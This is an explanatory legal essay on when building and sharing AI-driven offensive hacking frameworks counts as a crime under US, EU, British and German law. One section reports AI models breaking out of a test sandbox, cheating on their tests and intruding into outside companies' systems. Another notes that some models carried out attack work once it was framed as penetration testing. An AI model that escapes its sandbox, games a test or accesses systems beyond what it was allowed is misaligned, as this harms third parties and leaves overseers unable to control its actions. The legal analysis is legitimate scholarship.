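# When Building Offensive AI Tools Stops Counting as Security Research

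## Offensive AI tools and the two kinds of hacking offence

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that someone can fix them, and much of the work is attacking those systems. They write offensive tools, meaning software for breaking into computers or simulating a break-in. They run these tools against systems whose owners have agreed, and they often publish the code online for other testers. Criminals can download the same code. This problem is decades old, and lawmakers, courts and the security industry have worked out rough ways of handling it.

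Since 2025, developers have been connecting large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots, which can also write code and issue commands) to collections of hacking programs, and the combination can run much of an intrusion by itself. The best known of these tools, ARTEX, came out in the summer of 2026 as free software for authorised testing. By November, the FBI was warning that criminals were using it against organisations around the world (notice reproduced in JC Post, *FBI warning*, 2026).

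Whether building such a tool counts as security research or as supplying a weapon might depend on the tool's purpose, how the maker packages it, whether anyone pays for it, who receives it, how much help they get afterwards, or how many people it reaches. "Weapon" is a figure of speech here; the statutes use words such as "device" and "article".

### The basic vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. A recruitment website that lets applicants upload CVs has one if its server will run a program uploaded in place of a CV. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, in this case a specially prepared upload. A proof of concept is the smallest exploit that shows the flaw is real. It might make the server display a harmless message, which is enough to convince the owner but of little use to a thief.

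The payload is the program an exploit delivers, which runs once the attack has worked. In the proof of concept, the payload is the harmless message. In an extortion attack, it might be a program that scrambles the company's files. Attackers who want to stay inside a network usually install a payload that reports back to their server and waits for instructions. The software on that server is called command and control.

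A penetration test is an attack on a system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. A red team, also with permission, imitates a real attacker over a whole operation, often to see whether the defenders notice. The traffic that reaches the recruitment site may look the same in a penetration test and in a criminal attack. The difference is the owner's consent, and the code does not show whether the owner gave it.

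Offensive tools are dual-use in this sense, useful both for authorised testing and for crime. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) places ARTEX in a growing category of open-source platforms that security teams run against their own defences. Designing out the harmful use is much harder for these tools than for many other technologies, because testers have to do what a criminal would do, and a tool that could not break in would be a poor test. Still, some tools are more dual-use than others. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, think a US prosecution unlikely over technology that has many "(realistic) purposes", some of them perhaps criminal. The word "realistic" matters because a lawyer can think of a lawful use for nearly any program.

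### What is inside an AI attack tool

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls these products agentic offensive frameworks. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) uses the term for frameworks that automate stages of an attack with AI agents, which are language models that can take actions as well as produce text. Such a tool can be divided into four parts: a model, a harness, a library of techniques and an interface.

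The model does the reasoning, and the harness is the code around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the harness to the body, frame and wheels. The harness sends the user's goal to the model, along with instructions and a list of available programs. The model replies with a next step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the goal is met or the budget runs out. A single model can play several roles in this loop. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an open-source framework in which one agent takes the goal and coordinates three specialists: a researcher, a developer that plans the attack, and an executor that runs commands inside isolated containers.

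The library holds the know-how, some of it as ordinary hacking software that the model can call and some as prose. Black Lantern Security, a testing firm, explains that "skills" for Anthropic's Claude model are text files that enter the model's working memory only when a task calls for them, because that memory is limited. Testing firms have begun to pool such files. Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills* (2026) describes a public collection for offensive work that the firm SpecterOps had nearly finished building when Outflank joined. It also acknowledges initial confusion about skills, plugins and tool servers, because their functions overlap. The overlap also matters for the argument over weapons. A person could read a skill file as a tutorial, yet inside a harness it works much like a program, so it is not obvious whether someone who posts one is publishing a tutorial or a program.

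The interface is the screen or command line where the user names a target and reads the results. It largely determines who can use the rest. Meyers told ABC News that a few years ago would-be hackers might have had the intent but not the skill, and that with these harnesses "you only need the intent".

Many harnesses, including ARTEX, contain no model and instead send requests to a separate one. Training a capable model costs far more than writing a harness, and harness makers don't need to train their own because some companies rent out models over the internet and others offer them as free downloads. The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly chose cheap DeepSeek models from China, partly because those models showed no observable guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. Keeping the harness and model separate lets a user switch to whichever model is cheapest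 or most permissive. It also splits responsibility, since the harness maker can say that someone else supplied the model, and the model company can say that it never built a hacking tool.

CISA's view is that these frameworks add speed and scale but leave attackers' techniques and targets unchanged, which a maker might cite in defence. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, expects the code around the model to be what sets dangerous attackers apart. Its example is an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, which used about as many techniques as a medium-risk attacker would but stood out for the way an AI agent orchestrated them. The two views are compatible, because a harness may add no new techniques and still supply the part that makes an attack work.

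### From a finding to a product

Between noticing a flaw and running a hacking business there are a number of steps, and much of the disagreement about offensive tools is about where along them a person should stop. In rough order:

1. Finding a flaw. A researcher works out that the recruitment site runs uploaded programs. So far there are only notes.
2. Proving it. The researcher writes a proof of concept. Park and Albert suggest scoping such code carefully, so that it lends itself poorly to crime on a large scale.
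3. Automating it. A script now finds and exploits the flaw without a person steering. With an AI harness, automation can stretch from one flaw to a whole chain, from scouting the target to carrying off its data.
4. Packaging it for others. The author adds an installer, instructions and a menu. People who could never have written the exploit can now use it.
5. Publishing it. Anyone can take a copy, and the author cannot call the copies back. ARTEX's developer removed the original in October 2026, but forks (independent copies that other people maintain) stayed available.
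6. Selling it. The maker now has customers, and so has a chance to turn some of them away and a financial reason not to.
7. Supporting customers. The maker answers questions, fixes faults and updates the tool when defenders learn to spot it, and in the process tends to learn what the customers are doing.
8. Operating it for them. The supplier runs the attack on the customer's behalf. If the target's owner has agreed, this is what a penetration-testing firm does every day.

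Real projects skip steps or take them out of order, and a later step is not always worse. Publishing a tool for free probably puts it in front of more criminals than selling it to ten known companies does. But a person who posts code publicly knows almost nothing about who uses it, whereas a person who runs a help desk may know a great deal. A tool's reach is often a poor guide to what its maker knows about its users, so a rule based on one can miss the other.

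### Breaking in, and supplying the means

An access offence is a crime that a person commits by entering or damaging a computer without permission. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), often called the Budapest Convention, obliges its members to criminalise entry to any part of a computer system "without right". Further articles cover interception, damage to data and serious disruption. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty, access that the owner has authorised, for instance for testing, is not a crime. In Britain, section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies to anyone who makes a computer perform any function with intent to get access that they know is unauthorised, even if they fail to get it.

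Whether someone commits an access offence therefore depends mainly on permission, whatever tool they use. A signed contract protects a tester from this charge even if they use an AI framework, while an intruder who only guessed a password is still guilty.

A supply offence is a crime that a person commits by making, selling or sharing a hacking tool, whether or not they ever use it. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention covers producing, selling, importing, distributing and "otherwise making available" such tools. The person must intend that somebody use the tool for one of the access offences, and the tool must also meet a purpose test, which depends on what it is mainly for. According to the convention's explanatory report, "making available" includes putting a device online for others to use and compiling links that make such devices easier to reach.

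Suppose a programmer writes an intrusion tool, never uses it against anyone, and sells it to a man who says he wants to get into his former employer's network. The police arrest the buyer before he starts. Nobody has entered a computer, so neither of them has completed the offence of illegal access under the Convention. The programmer may still have committed a supply offence, because that crime consists of handing over the tool. Ordinary accomplice law would fit poorly, since it usually requires that the crime took place. The Convention's separate article on aiding and abetting also requires an intention that the offence be committed.

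Section 3A of the British Act goes further by considering what the supplier believes. Making or adapting an article is a crime if the person intends it for use in one of the Act's main offences. Supplying or offering it is a crime even without that intention, if the person believes such use is likely. A maker who expects criminal use but doesn't intend it could therefore face less legal risk by keeping the tool private than by publishing it.

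This is why a common defence of tool makers, that other people committed the crimes, is incomplete. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reported that the ARTEX developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with the software. That would be a good reply to an accusation of breaking in. But a supply offence concerns the maker's own conduct and depends on purpose and intent, which the denial does not settle.

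The Council of Europe justified punishing people who have not broken into anything by arguing that intruders need tools, that demand for those tools can create a black market, and that the criminal law should act "at the source", before the intrusion. It cited the 1929 Geneva Convention on currency counterfeiting as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect, because security testers need hacking tools, whereas no comparable profession needs forged banknotes. The drafters were aware of this problem. If they had covered only programs with no lawful use, prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case, and if they had covered every program, guilt would have depended on intent alone. They compromised on the purpose test and an explicit exclusion for tools that serve authorised testing.

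AI harnesses strain this scheme, though perhaps less than expected. The drafters chose technology-neutral wording so that the offences would apply to later inventions. Article 6 does not require a program to work unaided, so a harness that needs somebody else's model could fall within it. A general-purpose coding assistant with a folder of hacking skills is a harder case, because the model and the harness both have legitimate purposes and only the folder's status is in question.

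### What the evidence can show

A statute rarely makes clear how a prosecutor or judge will apply words such as "primarily" or "likely" to a tool that did not exist when the law was written. Park and Albert write that the legal status of security research in the United States is often ambiguous because the laws are broad and few cases have reached the courts.

A conviction gives a concrete example of what somebody was punished for, but it is easy to read too much into it. Defendants in these cases tend to have done several things, such as advertising to criminals, taking payment and helping with installation, so the verdict does not show which of them would have been enough alone. If the defendant pleaded guilty, a court may never have tested the legal argument.

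The histories of established testing tools show what the security trade came to tolerate, and platform rules show what a company will host, but neither determines what is lawful. A website can delete a legal program or leave an illegal one up for years. Export licences and customer checks are evidence of what governments and vendors consider dangerous enough to control. They also show whether such controls are practical.

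Measurements of misuse are evidence about the consequences of offensive tools, but they are biased. CISA reported numerous incidents involving agentic frameworks across US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. Authorised tests with the same software produce no incident for an agency to respond to, so these counts can show that harm is happening but not what share of the use is harmful.

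The absence of prosecutions is the weakest evidence of legality. US authorities have wide discretion, as Park and Albert point out, and may decline a case even when they know that someone has technically committed a crime. Private companies often decline to sue because of the cost and the damage to their reputation. Lawyers for universities and employers, by contrast, may discourage work that is common and probably legal. AI frameworks are also new. ARTEX had been public for about five months by December 2026, and criminal cases usually take longer than that to reach a verdict.

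## United States criminal law on making and sharing hacking tools

United States federal law has no general offence of supplying hacking tools. To charge a toolmaker, a prosecutor must either fit the conduct into a statute written mainly about break-ins or use one of two narrower statutes that ban particular kinds of device. A programmer who sells an intrusion tool to someone with a grudge against a former employer may therefore have committed several federal crimes or none, depending more on the programmer's dealings with the buyer than on the code.

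### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

The main hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, now section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Four of its seven offences require the defendant to have entered a computer without permission or gone beyond the permission they had. Someone who writes an exploit on their own laptop and posts it online has done neither, so those four matter only if the law treats another person's break-in as partly theirs. A fifth covers extortion threats. The provisions most relevant to toolmakers are therefore the other two offences, damage and password trafficking, and the rules on conspiracy and complicity.

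The damage offence in paragraph (a)(5)(A) covers a person who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation to a protected computer. It does not mention access. Almost any machine on the internet is a protected computer, because the definition includes computers that affect interstate or foreign commerce. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Scrambling a company's files counts, but only copying them probably doesn't, and a separate paragraph deals with stolen information.

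When the programmer emails his tool to the buyer, he transmits a program, but the buyer wanted it and it doesn't harm the buyer's computer. The harm comes when the buyer launches it at the victim. To convict the programmer of this offence, the government would have to show that he caused that second transmission and intended the damage. It would have a good argument against a supplier who hosts the command and control server and sends out payloads for customers, but a very weak one against someone who posted code on a public site and doesn't know who copied it. A first conviction can bring up to ten years in prison if the attack causes one of several listed harms, such as $5,000 of losses in a year.

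Paragraph (a)(6) is the nearest thing in the CFAA to a supply offence. It applies to a person who, knowingly and with intent to defraud, traffics in "any password or similar information" that lets someone into a computer without authorisation. Trafficking includes transferring the information to someone else, so the seller need not use it. "Similar information" most naturally means something like a password, such as a login token or an access code, and a general intrusion tool contains no credential for any particular computer. A prosecutor might still argue that an exploit qualifies because it also gets people into computers. The charge fits a toolmaker who bundles stolen logins with the software better than one who sells only the software. The maximum sentence for a first offence is one year, so the charge is unattractive in a serious case.

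Subsection (b) punishes conspiracy and attempt as severely as the completed offence. A conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime, and it is hard to decide when a sale amounts to such an agreement. Two Supreme Court cases from the 1940s are still the starting point for that question. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, and the Court held that knowing about the distilling did not make them conspirators. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), a drug wholesaler had supplied a small-town doctor with thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than any honest practice could use, and had encouraged the large orders. The Court upheld that conviction, partly because a restricted drug is much more easily put to criminal use than sugar.

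Offensive tools fall somewhere between the sugar in *Falcone* and the morphine in *Direct Sales*. Nobody needs a licence to write one, and security testers buy them routinely, but a seller can expect some buyers to be criminals. Under the reasoning in *Direct Sales*, the seller's pattern of dealing would probably matter more than the product. That pattern could include repeat orders, tailored changes, and encouragement after the seller learned what the customer was doing.

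### Aiding and abetting

The remaining route to liability is section 2 of title 18, under which a person who aids or abets a federal crime is punishable as if they had committed it. It requires a crime, an act that helps it along, and an intention to help it succeed, but no agreement. An article in Just Security on generative AI describes the same standard, under which the accused must take part consciously and culpably, and mere knowledge or passive involvement is not enough.

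Two recent Supreme Court decisions involved suppliers who were far from that line. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies had aided the Islamic State by letting its supporters use their services and by recommending its material, despite knowing the group was there. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the companies had treated the group like any other user and that failing to stop wrongdoing is quite different from taking part in it.

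The manufacturers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) were in a position closer to a toolmaker's. Mexico alleged that American gun manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, declined to impose tighter controls on those dealers, and designed some guns to appeal to cartel members. The Court, again unanimous, held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting. Mexico had not identified specific criminal sales that the manufacturers had helped, and indifference to crimes further down the supply chain is not the same as wanting them to happen. The designs didn't support the claim either, because many law-abiding customers also liked them.

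Both were civil suits that failed before trial, but the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting that also govern criminal cases. The rulings help the author of a free framework who knows only generally that criminals download it. They help someone who answers support tickets much less, because a ticket can identify a specific criminal transaction, which Mexico could not do. If a buyer writes that he is stuck inside his former employer's network and the programmer tells him what to try next, the programmer is taking part in the break-in.

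Liability for complicity also narrows when courts narrow the underlying crime, as the Supreme Court did in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The justices held, by six votes to three, that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by getting information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders. Using permitted parts for a bad reason isn't enough. The ruling helps, for example, the maker of a program that automates ordinary website accounts in breach of the site's terms. It does little for the maker of an intrusion tool, because an outsider who exploits a flaw in a server had no permission in the first place.

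Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only "the violator", and Congress ruled out suits under the Act for negligently designing software. A toolmaker who was merely careless therefore can't be sued under the CFAA, but might be under state law.

Congress could have filled this gap when the United States joined the Budapest Convention in 2006. Instead, the United States reserved the right not to apply the treaty's offences on making and supplying devices to tools designed mainly for damaging data or disrupting systems. Some states go further than the federal statute. Section 502 of California's Penal Code, for example, covers a person who knowingly and without permission provides a means of accessing a computer in violation of that section. This seems to fit the programmer's sale much better than the federal statute does.

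### Two statutes that ban devices

Congress has been willing to ban tools in narrower fields, and both statutes use a purpose test.

Section 2512 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, part of the 1968 wiretapping law, bans making, possessing, selling or shipping a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The maximum sentence is five years. The "reason to know" standard is lower than any the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act sets for a supplier. A defendant can be guilty without wanting anyone to eavesdrop or knowing of a particular victim.

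Whether a device is "primarily useful" for secret interception depends on its design. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060* lists examples from the legislative history, such as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and microphones disguised as cuff links or a stapler. Congress exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although they could also be used for spying. A disguise has little use in honest recording, so it is strong evidence of purpose. A separate rule makes it a crime to promote any device for use in secret interception, even an ordinary one.

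Section 2512 is awkward to apply to hacking software. Prosecutors have used it against phone spyware, which captures messages and calls. But an intrusion framework mostly breaks into machines and copies stored data, and courts have generally taken interception to mean capturing a communication in transit. A framework could still contain a module that falls under the section. The statute's exceptions are for communications companies and government bodies, together with their contractors. No exception mentions private security testers, who have to argue that their tool isn't primarily for secret use.

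The second statute is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, aimed at people who break digital locks on copyrighted works. The text, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, bans making, offering or providing a technology that meets any one of three tests:

- its maker designed or produced it primarily to get around a measure controlling access to a copyrighted work;
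- it has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that;
- the supplier, or someone working with the supplier, markets it for that use with the supplier's knowledge.

Meeting any one of these tests is enough, so a tool with legitimate uses can still become unlawful because of how it is advertised. The purpose test in the second item is also unusual because it depends on how a tool is used in the market as well as on what its maker intended. A developer of a free program might find it harder to show a "commercially significant" use than a company with paying customers.

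Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can reach security tools because software is itself a copyrighted work. A program that defeats the encryption on a router's firmware, so that a researcher can look for flaws, gets around an access control. Courts disagree on whether the section also covers tools with no connection to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about universal remote controls for garage doors, the Federal Circuit required some reasonable connection to infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit declined to require one. Most intrusion tools fall outside the section under the Federal Circuit's reading, but many more are at risk under the Ninth Circuit's. Criminal liability also requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial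 gain, so a seller can face prison, while someone who gives a tool away and gains nothing by it faces at most a civil suit under the section.

Section 1201(j) contains an exception for security testing that covers tools as well as tests. It lets a person develop and distribute technology "for the sole purpose" of testing a computer with its owner's authorisation. "Sole" is much stricter than "primarily", and a general attack tool that anyone can download would have difficulty qualifying. The exception also applies only if the technology does not otherwise violate the ban on tools, which removes much of its protection. A separate exception for encryption research is more practical in one respect, because it expressly lets a researcher share tools with collaborators and with people checking the work.

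Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to Section 1201's ban on bypassing digital locks, and Open Casebook's *Week 11* lists good-faith security research among those renewed. These exemptions cover only the bypassing itself, and Section 1201 expressly prevents anyone from using them as a defence to a charge of supplying tools. A researcher who is allowed to bypass a lock may therefore still be barred from publishing the tool used to do it.

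### The Justice Department's good-faith policy

In May 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors for the first time that they should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It took its definition of such research from the Register of Copyrights, who had written it for the section 1201 exemptions, and the new policy has a similar gap.

The Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual that federal prosecutors follow, defines good-faith research as accessing a computer only to test for, investigate or fix a flaw. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to improve security. Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research. The law firm Kaufman & Canoles points out in *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations* that the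 section also applies *Van Buren*. Prosecutors are not to bring cases over breaches of terms of service, such as embellishing a dating profile.

The definition does not cover writing a tool and handing it to others. A toolmaker who accesses no computer can still face a hacking charge, through either complicity or the damage offence. Under the manual, the Department will not charge access "without authorization" unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. That limit applies only to listed paragraphs, which do not include (a)(5)(A) and (a)(6), the two offences a toolmaker could commit without accessing anything. The manual also says that prosecutors should consider a case's deterrent value, which is higher when the case involves a new technique or a growing area of crime. A case about an AI attack framework could easily involve both.

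The policy is only guidance, even for the research it covers. Under the manual, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022) reported that lawyers advised researchers to remain cautious, because they could not use the policy as a defence and it did not protect them from civil suits. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors.

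The manual section still carries its May 2022 date, so the policy appears to have survived the change of administration. The Department has archived the press release with a standard warning that it may be out of date, but this does not change the policy. Enforcement priorities have shifted, however. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". The order is aimed at users, does not mention people who build or publish the tools, and creates no new crime.

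### When code counts as speech

A person who publishes code or instructions can also invoke the First Amendment. Park and Albert write that the amendment protects publishing code in many circumstances, including to illustrate a vulnerability, but that the legal risk grows the more specifically the author intends the code for crime. They add that the author's intention usually matters more than what people do with the code, and advise developers to keep records of why they built a tool.

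The leading case on code is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley ran the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website posted DeCSS, a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, and later linked to other copies. Film studios sued under section 1201. The trial judge rejected the security-testing exception because DeCSS was unrelated to testing anyone's computer and nobody had authorised a test. On appeal, the Second Circuit agreed with Corley that code is speech but ruled against him. The judges reasoned that, unlike a blueprint or a recipe, code can make a computer do something almost at once, without a person first having to understand it and decide to act. The government could therefore regulate what the program did if the rule served a substantial interest and burdened no more speech than necessary. The D.C. Circuit took much the same view of section 1201 in *Green v. Department of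 Justice* (2022).

The comparison with recipes fits skill files less well, because an AI agent can carry out their steps without any person deciding to act. No court has decided the question, but under the reasoning in *Corley*, one might treat such a file as partly functional and allow more regulation of it. Any sufficiently clear tutorial would then be functional too, including many that universities use for teaching.

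Written text that contains no code can also lose First Amendment protection, but only on unusual facts. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed closely. The Fourth Circuit let the case go ahead, and it later settled. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its summary judgment motion, that it meant the book to attract and assist would-be criminals. Few publishers will admit that, and without the concession the families would have had a far harder case. For a toolmaker, the practical danger is that private messages or advertisements on a criminal forum could prove the same intent.

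### Break-ins that nobody ordered

All these rules depend on what a person intended. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. Events in the summer of 2026 called that assumption into question.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, whose only link to the outside was a piece of third-party software. On 9 July they found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and took some 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm alert by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026). The models were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI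 acknowledged on 21 July that its models were behind it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

Anthropic also reviewed its records and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security exercises. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Two of the three organisations had not noticed. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s reporting, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents by late September, and Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies.

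Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could charge a company in OpenAI's position with recklessness. Paragraph (a)(5)(B) covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. Running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet does sound reckless, but recklessness in that paragraph applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended access to Hugging Face. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and crashed machines. Robert Morris hadn't meant to crash anything, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers, an intent that seems to be missing in OpenAI's case.

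Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, helped write the policies that steered prosecutors away from good-faith researchers. He reached the same conclusion. He told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for these incidents under the present statute. He doubted that amending the Act would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

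Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, disagreed, arguing that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know its model might do this. After the second, third or fourth, in Kajunju's view, the conduct is at least "knowing". Some evidence suggests that even the first company had notice. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to a May 2026 paper on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark, co-written by OpenAI staff. In those tests GPT-5.5 completed 210 challenges, but 90 didn't count because it had got in through a flaw other than the assigned one.

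Kajunju's argument is strong on foreseeability, but it does not quite fit the statute. Knowing that a model sometimes strays is different from knowing that it is now entering a particular company's server, and most of the relevant paragraphs also require intentional access. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) raises the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a court can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided finding out as though they knew. The doctrine might cover a company that switched off its logs, but it is harder to apply to one that monitored its agents badly.

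Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like a confession. They would, and this explains much of the public anger, but an employee has intentions that the law can attribute to the employer, and courts have not said that a model does. The Ninth Circuit touched on the question in August 2026, in Amazon's suit to stop Perplexity's AI browser from shopping on its site for customers. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the judges rejected an injunction against Perplexity and held that a person, not the software, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. It is difficult to determine which person that is.

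Alston & Bird sorts cases of hacking by AI agents according to what the user wanted. If a user tells an agent to break into a company, the agent is an instrument and the user is guilty in the ordinary way. If the user gives a vague order to a tool known for hacking, guilt depends on whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for the user to have acted knowingly. The hardest case is an agent that has permission to test one network and enters another, which could happen to any penetration tester who uses one of these products. Ignoring warnings or disabling safety controls would count against the tester, and Cohen and colleagues recommend writing down the reasons for every such decision beforehand.

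The absence of charges against the AI companies offers toolmakers little reassurance. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reported that some legal experts see an extremely high burden for prosecutors, partly because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack into other networks. The developer of a dedicated attack framework can't make the same claim about its design.

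As of mid-October 2026, no one had faced criminal charges over the incidents, though California's Attorney General had opened an inquiry, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. Hugging Face chose not to sue. A recent California law, described by Alston & Bird, prevents defendants from escaping civil liability solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

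At the start of October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the CFAA to make operators liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack and they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

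The senators had the large AI companies in mind, but the second rule could matter more to small toolmakers. The developer of a purpose-built attack framework always knows that it can hack, so the case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. That test could be hard to meet for open-source software, because anyone can copy the code and remove the safeguards. The rule would also bring federal law closer to a supply offence for one class of tool, with no need to prove that the maker wanted anyone to commit a crime. Because a harness and its model usually come from different suppliers, a court would first have to decide which supplier had developed the agent.

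## European and international law on hacking tools

A programmer who sells an intrusion tool to a man with a grudge is hard to prosecute in the United States because the CFAA has no general offence of supplying such tools. Most European countries have one, based on the Budapest Convention of 2001 and an EU directive of 2013. Each country wrote its own version, so the same sale could be a crime in London but not in Berlin.

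### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

Article 6 covers devices and programs "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception, damage to data or serious disruption, as well as passwords, access codes and similar data. Members must criminalise making these items, supplying them and obtaining them for use. They must also criminalise possession, although a country may require a minimum number of items. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty treats the number possessed as evidence of intent.

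Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime applies a purpose test to devices, including software, but not to passwords. A stolen password looks the same as one issued honestly, so guilt depends on what the person meant to do with it. With software, a court has to consider the program's purpose before the maker's intent. According to the convention's explanatory report, the device must be "objectively" designed or adapted mainly for crime, and this alone will usually exclude dual-use tools. In practice, it is hard to tell an attack program's purpose from the program itself, and the convention gives courts little guidance on what other evidence to consider.

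The word "adapted" matters for open-source software. Suppose someone publishes a framework that won't start until the user confirms permission to attack the target, and someone else copies it, removes the check and adds a module that scrambles hospital files. The modified copy could count as adapted for crime while the original remains a testing tool, even if nearly all the code is the same. Removing the check alone would be weaker evidence, because honest testers also strip out features that slow them down.

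Article 6 also requires the person to act deliberately and with what the report calls "specific (i.e. direct) intent" that somebody use the device for one of the listed offences. In continental criminal law, direct intent roughly means aiming at a result or being certain of it. Someone who posts a framework online and expects a few of the downloaders to be criminals probably doesn't have direct intent. But members can criminalise more than Article 6 requires.

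The act must also be "without right". In the Council of Europe's view, this requirement already excludes authorised testing, and the treaty's separate exclusion makes that explicit. The Council gives the examples of devices that manufacturers design to check the reliability of their own products or to test system security.

The exclusion covers only authorised testing. In a country where uninvited access is a crime, a researcher who writes a tool to probe strangers' systems has written a tool for committing that crime, however good the motive. The researcher's risk under a supply offence therefore depends partly on how the country treats uninvited access, so reforms to access law can affect toolmakers even if they never mention tools.

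A member of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime can opt out of most of Article 6 by entering a reservation, as the United States partly did, but it must still criminalise selling, distributing or making available passwords and access data.

### Article 7 of the EU directive

Directive 2013/40/EU, the European Union's law on attacks against information systems, builds on the Budapest Convention. Article 7, headed *Tools used for committing offences*, repeats most of the treaty's wording, including "designed or adapted primarily" and the requirement that the person intend the tool to be used for a listed offence. Member states can't enter a reservation. They may leave minor cases unpunished, but the maximum sentence for other cases must be at least two years. The directive doesn't require member states to punish possession.

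Article 7 has no exclusion for testing. Instead, the directive defines "without right" as conduct that the owner has not authorised or that national law does not permit, and its recitals (the explanatory statements before the articles) say that it imposes no liability for mandated security testing. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, so testers depend more on each country's implementing law than they would under the treaty.

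The European Union used almost the same test in a 2019 directive on payment fraud, which covers tools "primarily designed or specifically adapted" for that crime. The stated reason for this limit is that tools made for legitimate purposes are not in themselves a threat, even if criminals could use them. That reasoning is plausible for a card reader but less convincing for software whose legitimate purpose is breaking into computers. For such software, the test mostly separates makers by what they intended.

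### Germany: what the program is for

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, punishes anyone who prepares an offence of illegal access or interception by making, obtaining, selling, distributing or otherwise making available a program "whose purpose" is to commit it. Other sections extend it to damaging data and computer sabotage. The maximum sentence was one year at first and is now two.

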